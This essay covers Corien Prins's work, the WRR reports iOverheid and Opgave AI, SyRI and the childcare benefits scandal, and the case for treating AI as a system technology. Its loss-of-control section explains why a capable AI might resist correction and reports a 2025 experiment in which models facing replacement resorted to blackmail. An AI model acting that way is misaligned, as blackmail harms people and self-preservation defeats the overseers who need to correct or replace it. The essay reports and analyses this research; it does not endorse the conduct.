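# Corien Prins and the WRR report "Opgave AI": artificial intelligence as a system technology

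## Corien Prins's work on law and digital government

Corien Prins (born 1961) is a Dutch legal scholar who studies how digital technology changes the law and the position of the people subject to it. She is a professor at Tilburg University and, since April 2017, has chaired the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions. In 2021 the Council published *Opgave AI* (in English *Mission AI*, 2023), which compares artificial intelligence with electricity and the combustion engine and examines what such a technology requires of a society. The report is the Council's collective work, but Prins had by then spent more than twenty-five years working on law and computers, and ten years earlier she had led a Council report on how the Dutch government used its citizens' data.

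Prins studied Slavic languages and law in Leiden and became a professor in Tilburg in 1994. A year later, according to Tilburg University, she founded the research group that is now the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society. She was an ordinary member of the Council from 2008 to 2013, according to the WRR's *Appointment of new chairman of Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy* (2016). Between that term and her chairmanship, she was dean of Tilburg's law school. She leaves the Council in January 2027, after almost ten years as chair. The Ministerie van Algemene Zaken's *Benoeming nieuwe voorzitter WRR* (2026) names her successor from 1 February as Dirk Schoenmaker, a professor of finance in Rotterdam who works on sustainable finance and central banks.

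The Council's founding act requires it to provide scientific information on developments that may affect society in the long run and to identify problems early. The prime minister proposes its members and the council of ministers must approve them, so the government chooses the people meant to criticise its policy. Once appointed, they work independently, setting the Council's programme after consulting the prime minister and publishing their findings, though their advice is not binding. Cabinets can also put questions to the Council, and the AI report began with such a request in 2018.

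### iGovernment

Prins led the report *iOverheid*, which the Council presented to the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, on 15 March 2011. The English edition is *iGovernment*, by Prins, Broeders and colleagues. Dutch ministries at the time spoke of "eGovernment", meaning services such as online permit applications and partly pre-filled tax returns. People who think in those terms ask whether each new system works, whether it is secure and what it costs. Prins and colleagues wanted officials to ask where the information goes afterwards. Government offices share an address or a police record, combine it with other data, and end up using it for decisions that nobody had in mind when a clerk first entered it. Prins and colleagues call a government that runs on such linked flows an iGovernment, and they argue that the Netherlands already had one without knowing it.

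The network grew without anyone noticing because politicians decide on one system at a time, each time for a respectable reason, usually safety or efficiency. Later somebody proposes to link two systems, again for a good reason. Each decision is deliberate, but nobody decides on the network as a whole. The bodies that might object, such as the data protection regulator, the ombudsman and the parliamentary committees, also each look at only one application or one aspect. The Council therefore rejected the image of Big Brother, since there was no plot and no designer. The lack of a designer was nearly the whole problem, because it left nobody to set the network's limits.

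Ron Kowsoleea's case recurs through the book. A drug addict used his identity, and for thirteen years government systems listed Kowsoleea as a hard-drugs criminal. Investigators raided his home while his children were there, and border police arrested him at Schiphol airport. The National Ombudsman took up the case but could not trace the error through all the linked files. His case is extreme, but errors that could cause smaller problems were common. A study by the city of Amsterdam had found mistakes in 7.3 per cent of the addresses in its population register.

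The Council sorted the usual arguments about new systems into three groups. Security, effectiveness and efficiency are "driving" principles, the reasons for building a system. Privacy and freedom of choice are "underpinning" principles. Transparency and accountability are "process-based" principles, which let outsiders check how officials traded off the others. The driving principles tend to win, partly because one person's privacy looks small beside everyone's safety, and partly because there is no common unit for comparing the two. Prins and her colleagues asked government to make the argument in public and to admit any loss of privacy. They did not offer a formula, and they did not think privacy should always prevail, since too much of it can mean that the authorities never hear of a child in danger.

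They attached a "warning flag" to three uses of information. A flag is a call for extra care and not a ban.

- **Sharing information in a network.** An error spreads to every organisation that uses the data, while responsibility for correcting it belongs to none of them in particular.
- **Combining data from different sources into new information, such as a profile.** Facts lose the context in which someone collected them, and the official who reads the profile may not see that they have changed meaning.
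- **Acting in advance on a calculated risk.** Statistics that once informed policy for a whole group now mark out one person as a likely fraudster or abusive parent, and that person bears the cost if the calculation is wrong.

The authors describe a profile as a forecast of who somebody will be, and write that it can restrict a person's choices much as an old criminal record does. They also note that officials tend to trust the information on their screens. Government treated its data as correct by default and increasingly left it to citizens to prove otherwise.

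As a remedy, they proposed four new institutions. A permanent committee would report to parliament every year on "the state of information". An "iPlatform" would show citizens which records government held on them and who could see those records. An "iAuthority" could order every organisation in the network to correct an error, a power the ombudsman had lacked. A fourth organisation would improve how government commissions its computer systems. The proposal for a central authority is in some tension with their view that nobody could easily control a network from one central point. They answered that somebody must be able to make binding decisions, or the new authority would get the same runaround as the citizen.

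The computer industry's trade association gave Prins its ICT Personality Award for 2011 for the report, as Computable reported. In the cabinet's response, *Kabinetsreactie op WRR-rapport iOverheid*, Donner (2011) found valuable starting points for the government's own thinking, and discussed only general developments, not individual cases. A parliamentary committee discussed that response with Donner's successor in March 2012. None of the bodies the Council proposed was created in the form it had described. *iOverheid* had also noted that parliament had no committee for information, and the House of Representatives set up a standing committee on digital affairs in 2021. Prins (2025), in *Kennismaking Vaste Commissie Digitalisering Eerste Kamer*, was still recommending the same three groups of principles when the Senate's digitalization committee invited her in February 2025.

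### Purpose or interest

Prins has criticised rules that most privacy lawyers defend. European data protection law rests in part on purpose limitation, which means that anyone who collects personal data must state the purpose and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. In *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis*, Moerel and Prins (2016) argued that this principle should be dropped as a separate test. Lokke Moerel is a practising lawyer and a professor at Tilburg, and the paper deals mainly with companies.

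The argument starts from big data and from household devices that record all the time. Much of the value of such data lies in uses that nobody foresaw. A company that has to name its purpose in advance will therefore either name one so broad that it excludes nothing, or rule out later uses that would have harmed no one. Moerel, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, held that people care less about the purpose than about the interest that the use of the data serves. A thermostat, for example, might record when a family is at home so as to heat the house. The maker would depart from that purpose both by using the records to spot a failing boiler and by selling them to an insurer, but most families would object only to the sale. Moerel and Prins concluded that the legal test should be whether a legitimate interest justifies the use and outweighs the interests of the person concerned.

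The idea met objections quickly because a version of it was already in the member states' draft of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The draft would have let a company reuse data for an incompatible purpose if its legitimate interests outweighed those of the individual. Europe's privacy regulators and many campaign groups feared that this would make purpose limitation meaningless. Moerel and Prins disputed that in *On the Death of Purpose Limitation*, arguing that the weighing of interests is itself the protection. The final regulation left the clause out. In the Netherlands, the legal scholar Bart van der Sloot asked whether such an overhaul was a necessity or a demolition, and Moerel and Prins (2017) replied in *Discussie over gegevensbescherming en de 'Homo Digitalis'*.

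The difficulty with the proposal is that the company that wants the data is the first to weigh the interests, and an outsider can check a stated purpose more easily than a private judgement about whose interests count for more. Stated purposes, however, are often so vague that there is little to check. Still, the proposal fits a little awkwardly with *iGovernment*, which warns that information drifts away from the setting in which someone collected it. Both works express a distrust of fixed categories and a preference for open argument about interests, which depends heavily on outsiders being able to follow the argument.

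### AI in the courts

Judges are the outsiders with the most power to do so, and from 2018 Prins turned to what AI would mean for them. With Jurgen van der Roest she published *AI en de rechtspraak* (2018) in the Dutch lawyers' weekly *Nederlands Juristenblad*, and in January 2019 she gave judges a lecture on the subject, which Rechtstreeks (2019) reported at length. She told them that talk of a "robot judge" was a distraction, because such a machine was a long way off while AI was already coming into the courtroom in other ways.

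AI can enter a court case through the parties. Large law firms were hiring AI companies to analyse their files before a hearing, which a private citizen on the other side could not do. Prins asked what then remains of equality of arms, the rule that both sides must have a fair chance to put their case. AI can also enter through the decision being contested. If the tax office has used a self-learning system to reach a decision, it is unclear how a citizen can prove it wrong when nobody can explain how the system reached it. Companies were also already selling analyses of the courts. Because the Dutch judiciary publishes only a small part of its rulings, such an analysis can make a rare case look typical. Prins advised courts to consider studying their own files, for instance to see which kinds of reasoning lead to appeals, because otherwise others would do it with worse data.

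She offered a "compass" for deciding how far to go. Its first part is legitimacy, which means that the machinery may not take over from the human and that a judge who uses a data analysis must always say so. The second is care with data, which for her includes autonomy and human dignity as well as privacy. The third is the manner of innovation, where she preferred small pilots to a national launch so that courts could still turn back. She also wanted courts to discuss which correlations they should never look for.

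In the same issue of the weekly, Henry Prakken, a professor of legal informatics, made a different point, that predicting a ruling is not the same as deciding a case (Prakken, 2018). A program may find that four in five claims of some type fail, but that is no legal reason to reject the next one. Prins and Van der Roest accepted much of this, since they too described a judgment as fitting a case into a whole legal system and tradition. But the point counts against Prins's more hopeful passages, because a judge who sees the pattern before reading the file may find it hard to ignore, even if the machine only "supports" the decision.

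Events have roughly followed her order. The Netherlands has no robot judges, but in June 2024 a judge in Gelderland estimated the lifespan of solar panels partly with ChatGPT. *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* opens with this case. The judge named the tool in the judgment, as Prins's compass requires, but the parties may not have been able to do anything with that knowledge. In *AI en rechtspraak*, Beekhof and de Kluiver (2026) discuss RechtspraakGPT, which the Dutch courts recently began using, and ask how a judge's use of AI fits with each side's right to respond to what the judge relies on.

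### SyRI

Two Dutch affairs tested the warnings in *iOverheid*, published in 2011. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a tool for finding fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. Parliament gave it a legal basis, which took effect in 2014. Municipalities and national agencies could jointly ask the social affairs minister to examine an area. A separate bureau then combined their files, which could cover seventeen categories of data, including work, debts, housing, benefits and education. It replaced names with codes and compared the result with a risk model. If the model flagged someone, the bureau restored the person's identity. After a further check by the labour inspectorate, that person could be entered, without being told, in a register of people worth investigating.

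All three warning flags applied to SyRI. A coalition of civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers took the state to court, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor citizens could check how it worked. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a danger that it would link poverty or a migrant background with fraud. They could not establish whether the safeguards prevented this. The government did not appeal.

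The ruling supports the central point of *iGovernment*, that without transparency no one can judge whether the balance between security and privacy is fair. It also answers the question Prins had put to the judges a year earlier about the citizen's position against a system that gives no reasons. It deals less with wrong data, because the court reviewed the law and did not check individual files for people SyRI had wrongly marked. The ruling is awkward for *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis*, because purpose limitation was among the principles the judges used to find the law inadequate. Moerel and Prins had companies in mind, so the case does not refute them, but it shows that the old rule is still useful when the party weighing the interests also wants the data.

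### The childcare benefits scandal

The other affair, over childcare allowances, did far more damage. The Dutch tax office pays parents the allowance in advance and settles the account later. In its search for fraud, it stopped payments to whole groups of parents at once, often because they used the same childminding agency. It also reclaimed an entire year's allowance over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros, and those whom officials marked as having acted with intent or gross negligence could not get a normal repayment plan. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, many with a migrant background, and some lost their homes.

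A self-learning model contributed to this by ranking applications by risk, with Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as one of its indicators. Staff manually checked the applications with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2022 it also fined the tax office 3.7 million euros over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

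The blacklist is close to what Prins and colleagues had described in 2011, a label that follows people from file to file without their knowledge and that they cannot remove. An iAuthority with binding powers might well have helped there. The risk model also fits their description, because it applied group statistics to individuals. The reclaims, however, came from a harsh law and a still harsher reading of it, and many of the same families would have been ruined even if the data had been perfectly accurate. Prins had told judges in January 2019 that they had to protect people against unjust decisions by bodies such as the tax office, and she saw the obstacle as systems whose decisions could not be explained. But the highest administrative court had itself upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, and gave it up only in October 2019. Judges could have seen that a year's allowance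 was too much to take back over a missing signature without examining an algorithm.

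## Why the report calls AI a system technology

When the childcare scandal brought down the cabinet, the Council had been working on AI for more than two years. The State Secretary for Economic Affairs had submitted the cabinet's request on 11 June 2018, according to Blok's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2021). The cabinet wanted to know how AI would affect public values, the things a society wants to protect or promote, such as privacy, equality and due process. According to the WRR's *Verslag van de Hollands Spoor-bijeenkomst over Artificiële Intelligentie* (2018), ministers hoped AI would help to predict crimes and health risks and to keep pupils from dropping out of school. They worried about discrimination, the steering of citizens' behaviour, and systems that nobody could check or correct. Several of the hopes involved acting in advance on a calculated risk,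 a practice to which Prins's 2011 report had attached a warning flag.

Prins was the Council member responsible for the project, and senior researchers Haroon Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers coordinated it. The team interviewed more than 170 experts from ministries, regulators, companies, universities and campaign groups, and visited NATO and the French government. It also drew on working papers, including one about AI as a general-purpose technology. The resulting report, *Opgave ai* (2021), by Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, went to the prime minister on 5 November 2021 as the advice of the whole Council.

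The English edition, *Mission AI*, by Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, followed in January 2023. They adapted the text for foreign readers, replacing Philips and Schiphol airport with Airbus and Spotify as examples of companies using AI, but did not bring it up to date. ChatGPT had come out two months before publication, but the newest language model in the book's opening list of AI news is GPT-3, from 2020. The *Journal of Communication Inquiry* reviewed the book in June 2024.

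### The economists' three criteria

By 2021 the comparison with electricity was common. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had called AI "the new electricity", and a Google search for the slogan in January 2020 returned about 37,000 hits, according to *Engines of Power* (2021). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, preferred to compare AI with fire. Prins also made the comparison herself, saying in the oncologie.nu interview *WRR geeft overheid en samenleving huiswerk over AI* that AI was best compared with electricity, the combustion engine or the computer. The Council complained that few of the many people who had hinted at such a likeness had worked it out.

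The report's classification of AI, in chapter 4 of the book, starts from the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, which has countless uses, like electricity, rather than one, like a lawnmower. In the 1990s Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three criteria for such technologies, and Sheikh and colleagues test AI against each.

- **Pervasiveness.** Many sectors must use the technology in many products and processes. The authors point to AI in factories, farming, medicine, finance, entertainment and government, and judge it well on the way.
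- **Room for improvement.** The technology must keep getting cheaper and more efficient. They cite the steady doubling of computing power and a run of scientific advances, and see no difficulty.
- **Complementary innovation.** The technology must prompt inventions in the sectors that use it, which then raise productivity across the economy. AI was "simply too young", they write, for anyone to demonstrate this conclusively.

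The theory depends mainly on complementary innovation. When the technology improves, the industries that use it have more reason to invent things around it, and their spending then pays for further improvement. Progress can also stall if producers and users each wait for the other. To fill the gap in the evidence, "Opgave AI" cites forecasts of large productivity gains by Accenture, PwC, McKinsey and Deloitte, which all sell advice on adopting AI. A few lines later it concludes that AI satisfies all three criteria, without repeating the reservation about the evidence. This is a small slip, but the rest of the chapter depends on AI belonging in the same class as electricity.

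Economists now express fewer doubts. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the field, states flatly that AI meets all three conditions. But economists still disagree about how much AI adds to productivity. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential forecasts from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both used the same formula but reached very different conclusions because their assumptions differed.

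### Why the Council chose another term

The Council classed AI as a general-purpose technology but chose not to use that term. Economists who write about such technologies mostly try to measure their effect on growth, while the Council was more interested in how they change the way people live and work. It also wanted to stay out of a long dispute about which inventions qualify (one count lists twenty-eight) and when each era began. Finally, "general-purpose" emphasizes a technology's versatility, which was not what the Council most wanted officials to notice.

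"System" has two meanings in the new term. The technology is itself a system of parts. Electricity needs generators, cables and batteries, and AI needs data and hardware. The technology also changes many systems in society, through a long process of adaptation, trial and negotiation that the Council calls embedding. The Council keeps Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria as the defining characteristics of a system technology, so the new name changes what it looks at but hardly changes which technologies qualify.

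Some months before the Council's report, the economists Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) also described AI as a system, but they rejected the classification that the Council accepted, that of a general-purpose technology. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, they applied the same criteria and found the label premature and probably wrong. They largely accepted that AI meets the criteria of improvement and complementary innovation, but they doubted that it is pervasive, a criterion the Council considered fairly clearly met. They define a general-purpose technology as a single thing that other industries build into their products. AI combines algorithms, computing power and data, each with its own industry and rules, and it becomes large the way infrastructure does. They therefore proposed calling it a "large technical system". The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?*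 (2024), uses the Council's term, "system technology", and finds that AI shares essential features with the internet.

Part of their objection has weakened. In 2021 they wrote that, with few exceptions, a neural network was tied to one task, such as recognising images. *Position* (2023), a critical review of common claims about language models, still held that these models were hard to call general-purpose, partly because they were not one recognisable technology. A single model now translates, writes software and summarises contracts, and companies build it into thousands of products, which is close to what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. But Vannuccini and Prytkova's other point still holds. If AI is an infrastructure, a government has to watch who owns the chips and the data as well as how people use the technology. The Council's term "system technology" allows for that better than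 the economists' term "general-purpose technology".

### More like electricity than like the engine

By the argument of chapter 4, electricity is a closer comparison for AI than the combustion engine, although the book's last chapter calls AI the combustion engine of the twenty-first century. An engine is an object, but AI, like electric current, reaches people only as part of another product or service. For example, a watch or a thermostat may run on AI much as a lamp or a radio runs on electricity.

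Electricity and AI also began in a similar way. Researchers worked on electricity, and later on AI, long before anyone saw the profitable uses. The builders of combustion engines, by contrast, knew from the start what they wanted an engine for, and commercial motives came in early. Sheikh and colleagues call the engine "use-radical" and the other two "technology-radical". This matters for policy because officials cannot write rules for uses that nobody has thought of.

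"Opgave AI" compares AI's relation to the state more closely to that of biotechnology than to that of space travel. The American military research agency DARPA paid for much of the early work, but that was basic research, and military uses are a small part of AI's uses. Governments therefore have less control over AI than they had over rockets. The report adds that innovation is more decentralised in AI than in biotechnology, which makes common standards harder to set. In the same year, Vannuccini and Prytkova saw market power gathering among a few producers, which better describes the most advanced models today.

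AI has also arrived in a different kind of society. The steam engine developed in Britain under a government that mostly left industry alone, and the car in a period when governments expected to steer the economy. AI came when many people resisted such steering. Yet citizens have far more say now than during the Industrial Revolution, when most factory workers were too poor to have much power. People now expect a share in the benefits of a new technology and are less willing to accept its harms, a change Trajtenberg has called the "democratization of expectations". Markets, trade agreements and technical standards are more international too, so a country the size of the Netherlands has less control over them.

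### Lessons from earlier technologies

The chapter's main lesson is that a society and a system technology change each other, often over decades. The electrification of factories shows why. American factories gained little from electric power until their owners rearranged the buildings around small electric motors, which according to *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) happened decades after electricity arrived. The motors worked from the beginning, but the buildings and the habits of the people in them took much longer to change. Sheikh and colleagues expect the same of AI. They grant that technologies now spread around the world faster than before, but doubt that people learn to trust and use them any faster.

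Their other main lesson is that nobody can foresee the effects of such a technology. Thomas Edison meant his talking machine for dictation in offices. Early motorists believed that the thin air they breathed at speed was good for the lungs. The book's recurring example is horse manure. It filled city streets around 1900, stank and spread disease, so many people welcomed the car as the clean alternative. The car did rid the streets of manure, but they did not foresee exhaust fumes or what traffic would do to the streets, because they thought of the car as a carriage without a horse. Later the car gave young people a new freedom and the police far more power over citizens' private lives.

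The cabinet had asked how AI affects public values, and this history is why the Council did not answer with a list. One inventory had already counted more than 300 sets of ethical principles for AI, most of them built around privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and a few others. The Council thought such lists useful for current disputes but objected to relying on them. Any list made so early is provisional. An official listing the values affected by the car in 1905 would surely have included hygiene and probably left out privacy. The values AI affects also depend on where people use it, such as health in a hospital or safety in traffic. And a system technology can change what people understand by a value, as the car did with freedom.

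The argument is sound, but the claim that AI may affect every value is almost impossible to disprove and gives officials little to act on. The judges in the SyRI case needed only one entry from the usual lists, the right to private life, to strike down the law. The Council replaced the list with five tasks that it says every society faces with a system technology, from correcting false ideas about the technology to finding the country's place among others. It also drew a more encouraging lesson from the car, that rules need not hold a technology back. Seat belts, insurance and driving tests made driving safer, and probably more popular.

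### A history of winners

The WRR chose steam, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer as comparisons for AI, knowing that all of them had succeeded. People living through an invention's early years don't know whether it will succeed. Vannuccini and Prytkova list other technologies that scholars have proposed as general-purpose, including carbon nanotubes and 3D printing. Sheikh and colleagues mention in a footnote that the Dutch Health Council once analysed nanotechnology as an "enabling technology", a related idea, but they don't draw any warning from it. Nanotechnology has been useful, but it has not transformed society. Calling AI a system technology in 2021 was therefore partly a bet. It looks like a good one now, but comparing a new technology with past successes could also have led the WRR to the wrong classification.

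A history of successful technologies may also mislead readers about harm. Cars killed people and factories sold adulterated milk before inspectors and regulators caught up. Anyone who reads only such cases will tend to think that early damage is a necessary part of learning and that there is time to repair it. "Opgave AI" does discuss technologies that met lasting resistance, such as genetically modified crops and nuclear power, but mainly to show how much depends on public perception. It says little about damage that no later adaptation can repair.

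Scholars who worry most about such damage tend to compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, describes proposals for an international monopoly over computing power, modelled on early plans for atomic energy. The analogy with electricity leads instead to training, standards and inspection. In both cases, the choice of precedent determines much of the policy before anyone has looked closely at AI. The Council could have studied failures, as scholars who use the nuclear analogy do. They often discuss the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and take its collapse as a warning against any scheme that locks in one country's lead.

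The Council wrote that history does not simply repeat itself and that it was looking for general patterns, without a rigid framework. This defends its claims about process, such as how slowly factories adapt and how badly people predict, but it gives less support to the hope that things will turn out well in the end.

### Technology that acts

AI helps to design better AI, whereas a dynamo never helped to design a better dynamo. This is the most serious difference between AI and the other technologies on the Council's list. The book partly anticipates it. Drawing on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, it describes "third-order" technologies, which act on other technologies with no person in between. In a self-driving car, for example, the control system rather than a driver decides when to brake. The book notes that this raises questions of control and liability, but it does not consider what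 would happen to its timetable if the technology took part in its own improvement.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions that study and describes a separate set of METR tests in which AI models did less well. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a clear acceleration to the "reasoning" models of 2024, but warns that it may not extend to work whose quality is hard to check.

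This doesn't refute the lesson about adaptation on both sides, but it changes one of the conditions. In the old factories only people could rearrange the machines and routines, whereas AI agents can do some of the rearranging, at least where the work is done on a computer. If they come to do most of it, the decades it took to adapt to electricity will be a poor guide to how long adapting to AI will take.

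### Fast models and slower firms

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured how fast AI models are improving for METR. They time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

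Such numbers describe well-defined tasks, and office work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is a commentator arguing a case, and the two kinds of figure do not measure quite the same thing, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss on those grounds.

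What happens after the task is done matters more for the Council's argument. In a study reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Chen and Stratton (2026) offer an explanation in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They followed 718 firms through 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, programmers wrote more code, but colleagues took longer to review it, left more comments and sent a larger share back for changes.

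This looks much like the electric motor in the old factory building. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies likewise said that the most valuable uses of AI often meant reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. Those companies buy AI from Anthropic, so they may well be keener on it and further along than most.

The Council was right that a capable machine does not change an organisation by itself, but the evidence is weaker for its view that the change will take decades. Thirty per cent more software is a large gain from such new tools, and the firms in these studies were still working out how to use them while the tools kept changing. Chen and Stratton found that the bottleneck is people checking a machine's work. If models learn to do that checking well, the bottleneck could disappear within a few years, at least in software. Medicine and the courts will probably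 take longer, because the law often requires a person to be responsible for the decision.

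## Public understanding, practical use and participation

For each of its five tasks, the Council posed a question and named a change it wanted from government in the coming years.

| Task | Question | Change asked of government |
|---|---|---|
| Demystification | What are we talking about? | From fiction to facts |
| Contextualization | How will the technology work in practice? | From abstraction to application |
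| Engagement | Who should be involved? | From monologue to dialogue |
| Regulation | What frameworks do we need? | From reaction to action |
| Positioning | Where do we stand internationally? | From nation to network |

Six of the eleven recommendations belong to the first three tasks, which concern people and workplaces more than law. The Dutch cabinet agreed with most of this advice in its *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’* of 7 October 2022, often by pointing to programmes that were already running. It is therefore hard to tell how much difference the advice made.

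### Eight myths

Sheikh and colleagues discuss eight beliefs about AI that they call myths. Three concern how it works: that it is neutral, more rational than people, and a black box. Two concern its future, that it will soon equal humans and that it could turn against them. The other three are older beliefs about digital technology: that governments should leave it alone, that it could not have taken another form, and that it can solve any social problem. Sheikh and colleagues do not think all eight are simply false, and they grant, for example, that an algorithm can be more neutral than a person.

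"Opgave AI" uses COMPAS as its main example against the idea that AI is neutral. This American program estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, and it overestimated the risk for black people and underestimated it for white people. Biased data can cause this, but so can the choice of a definition of fairness. "Opgave AI" states that no algorithm can satisfy more than one such definition at once. The mathematical result covers only certain combinations of definitions, and it applies when groups differ in how often the predicted event happens and the predictions are imperfect.

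Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A program flags 80 per cent of the future reoffenders in each group, and in each group 80 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. By both measures it treats the groups alike. However, in the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, and those 10 are a fifth of the 50 who will not reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, and those 4 are a twentieth of the 80 who will not reoffend. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. Somebody has to make the political decision about which kind of equality matters more.

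A real pattern in the data can also lead a program to a wrong result. One chess program detected that players who gave away their queen often won, and it began to rate the sacrifice as a good move, although strong players make it only when they can see checkmate coming. Sheikh and colleagues are harsher about software that is supposed to read emotions from faces, because they consider the theory behind it unproven. That theory, from the 1960s, holds that people have six basic emotions. Companies were already selling the software for job interviews.

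"Black box" covers several situations that need different remedies. Some systems are obscure only to laypeople, as a lift is. Others are closed because a company or an agency keeps them secret, as the government did with SyRI. Officials had named SyRI's forerunner "Black Box". New laws or better contracts can open secret systems. In some deep-learning systems, the computation itself is too complex for a person to follow, and "Opgave AI" left open whether enough time would make it clear. That question is still open in 2026. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a large language model, but they cannot fully explain why it gave a particular answer.

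### Superintelligence and loss of control

Sheikh and colleagues doubted that AI would soon equal humans, mainly because a system can succeed in a demonstration and still fail in ordinary use. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but nearly 95 per cent of the show's answers are titles of Wikipedia pages. A cancer centre in Texas later ended its work with Watson because some of the program's recommendations were unsafe. All existing AI was "narrow", they wrote, and human-level AI was "far beyond the reach of current methods". They still rejected the AI researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about human-level AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They sided with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, because companies were already investing heavily in building such systems.

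The caution about demonstrations in "Opgave AI" still holds in December 2026, but its forecast that human-level AI was a very distant prospect does not. A single model now does the work of many narrow ones, and METR's measurements show how far the best models have come in software. These models come from the same line of work as GPT-3, whose newspaper essay the report had used as an example of a misleading demonstration. The report did say that fundamental breakthroughs would have to come first, and the "reasoning" models of 2024 could count as one, but they came only three years after the report. AI still does worse than people at some things, but the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI, which the report listed among the speculative scenarios, no longer looks far-fetched.

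"Opgave AI" also calls it a myth that a malign AI could turn against humans, and says the subject distracts people from nearer dangers. It quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who holds that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply goals of its own. But the report accepts that a machine could do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal too well. It retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that has to make as many paper clips as possible and wipes out humanity so that it can use all matter undisturbed.

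Bostrom and Russell are among the best-known people who warn about losing control of AI, and their argument doesn't depend on malice. A machine is less likely to reach almost any goal if somebody switches it off, and more likely to reach it with more money or computing power. A capable planner would therefore have a reason to resist correction, even without a lust for power or fear of death. Pinker's distinction between being clever and wanting something doesn't answer this, because people give the machine its goal. "Opgave AI" thus refutes the version of the danger found in films and concedes much of the serious one, but none of these six recommendations deals with a system that resists correction.

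In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed models from several companies in a simulated office and gave them information that they were about to be replaced. Some of them resorted to blackmail to prevent it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. They also don't show that a model fears anything. But a model can evidently act to preserve itself without being programmed to, which makes it harder to dismiss the worry as a projection of human qualities onto machines.

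Prins spoke about hopes and fears more evenly in her 2022 interview with oncologie.nu. She said that in its many conversations the Council had mostly met people at two extremes, those who thought AI could solve almost every problem in society and those who distrusted it. Inflated expectations lead to ill-considered uses and then to disappointment, while exaggerated fears lead people to reject a technology that could have helped them. Her remedy was "AI-wijsheid", or AI literacy. For example, a doctor should be able to explain to a patient that AI played a part in the choice of treatment. This is good advice for a hospital choosing software, but for AI as a whole it leaves out the mistake of expecting too little, which the Council itself made.

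### Learning in government and the algorithm register

The Council saw both extremes inside government too. In April 2020 the Dutch government held an "appathon" to develop a coronavirus app, although it was far from certain that the health services needed one. New Zealand simply asked people to keep a diary of their contacts. After SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal, officials became wary of algorithms in general. The report's first recommendation is therefore that government make learning about AI an explicit aim, by starting with small projects, evaluating them often and allowing for mistakes.

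When a benefits office makes mistakes, they affect people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The Council added that public values must not suffer, but it did not explain how an office can learn from mistakes it is not supposed to make. The cabinet agreed with the recommendation and mentioned courses for civil servants, a budget for innovation and a preference for small trials.

The second recommendation is to spread AI literacy among the public, beginning with algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms that government bodies use. Amsterdam already had a register that covered parking enforcement and the search for illegal subletting, among other things. For each algorithm, it described the training data, how officials used the results and the measures against bias. Parliament had asked for a national register on 19 January 2021, four days after the cabinet resigned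 over the childcare scandal. The Council thought a register would be of little use unless people discussed its contents, and it wanted regular reviews.

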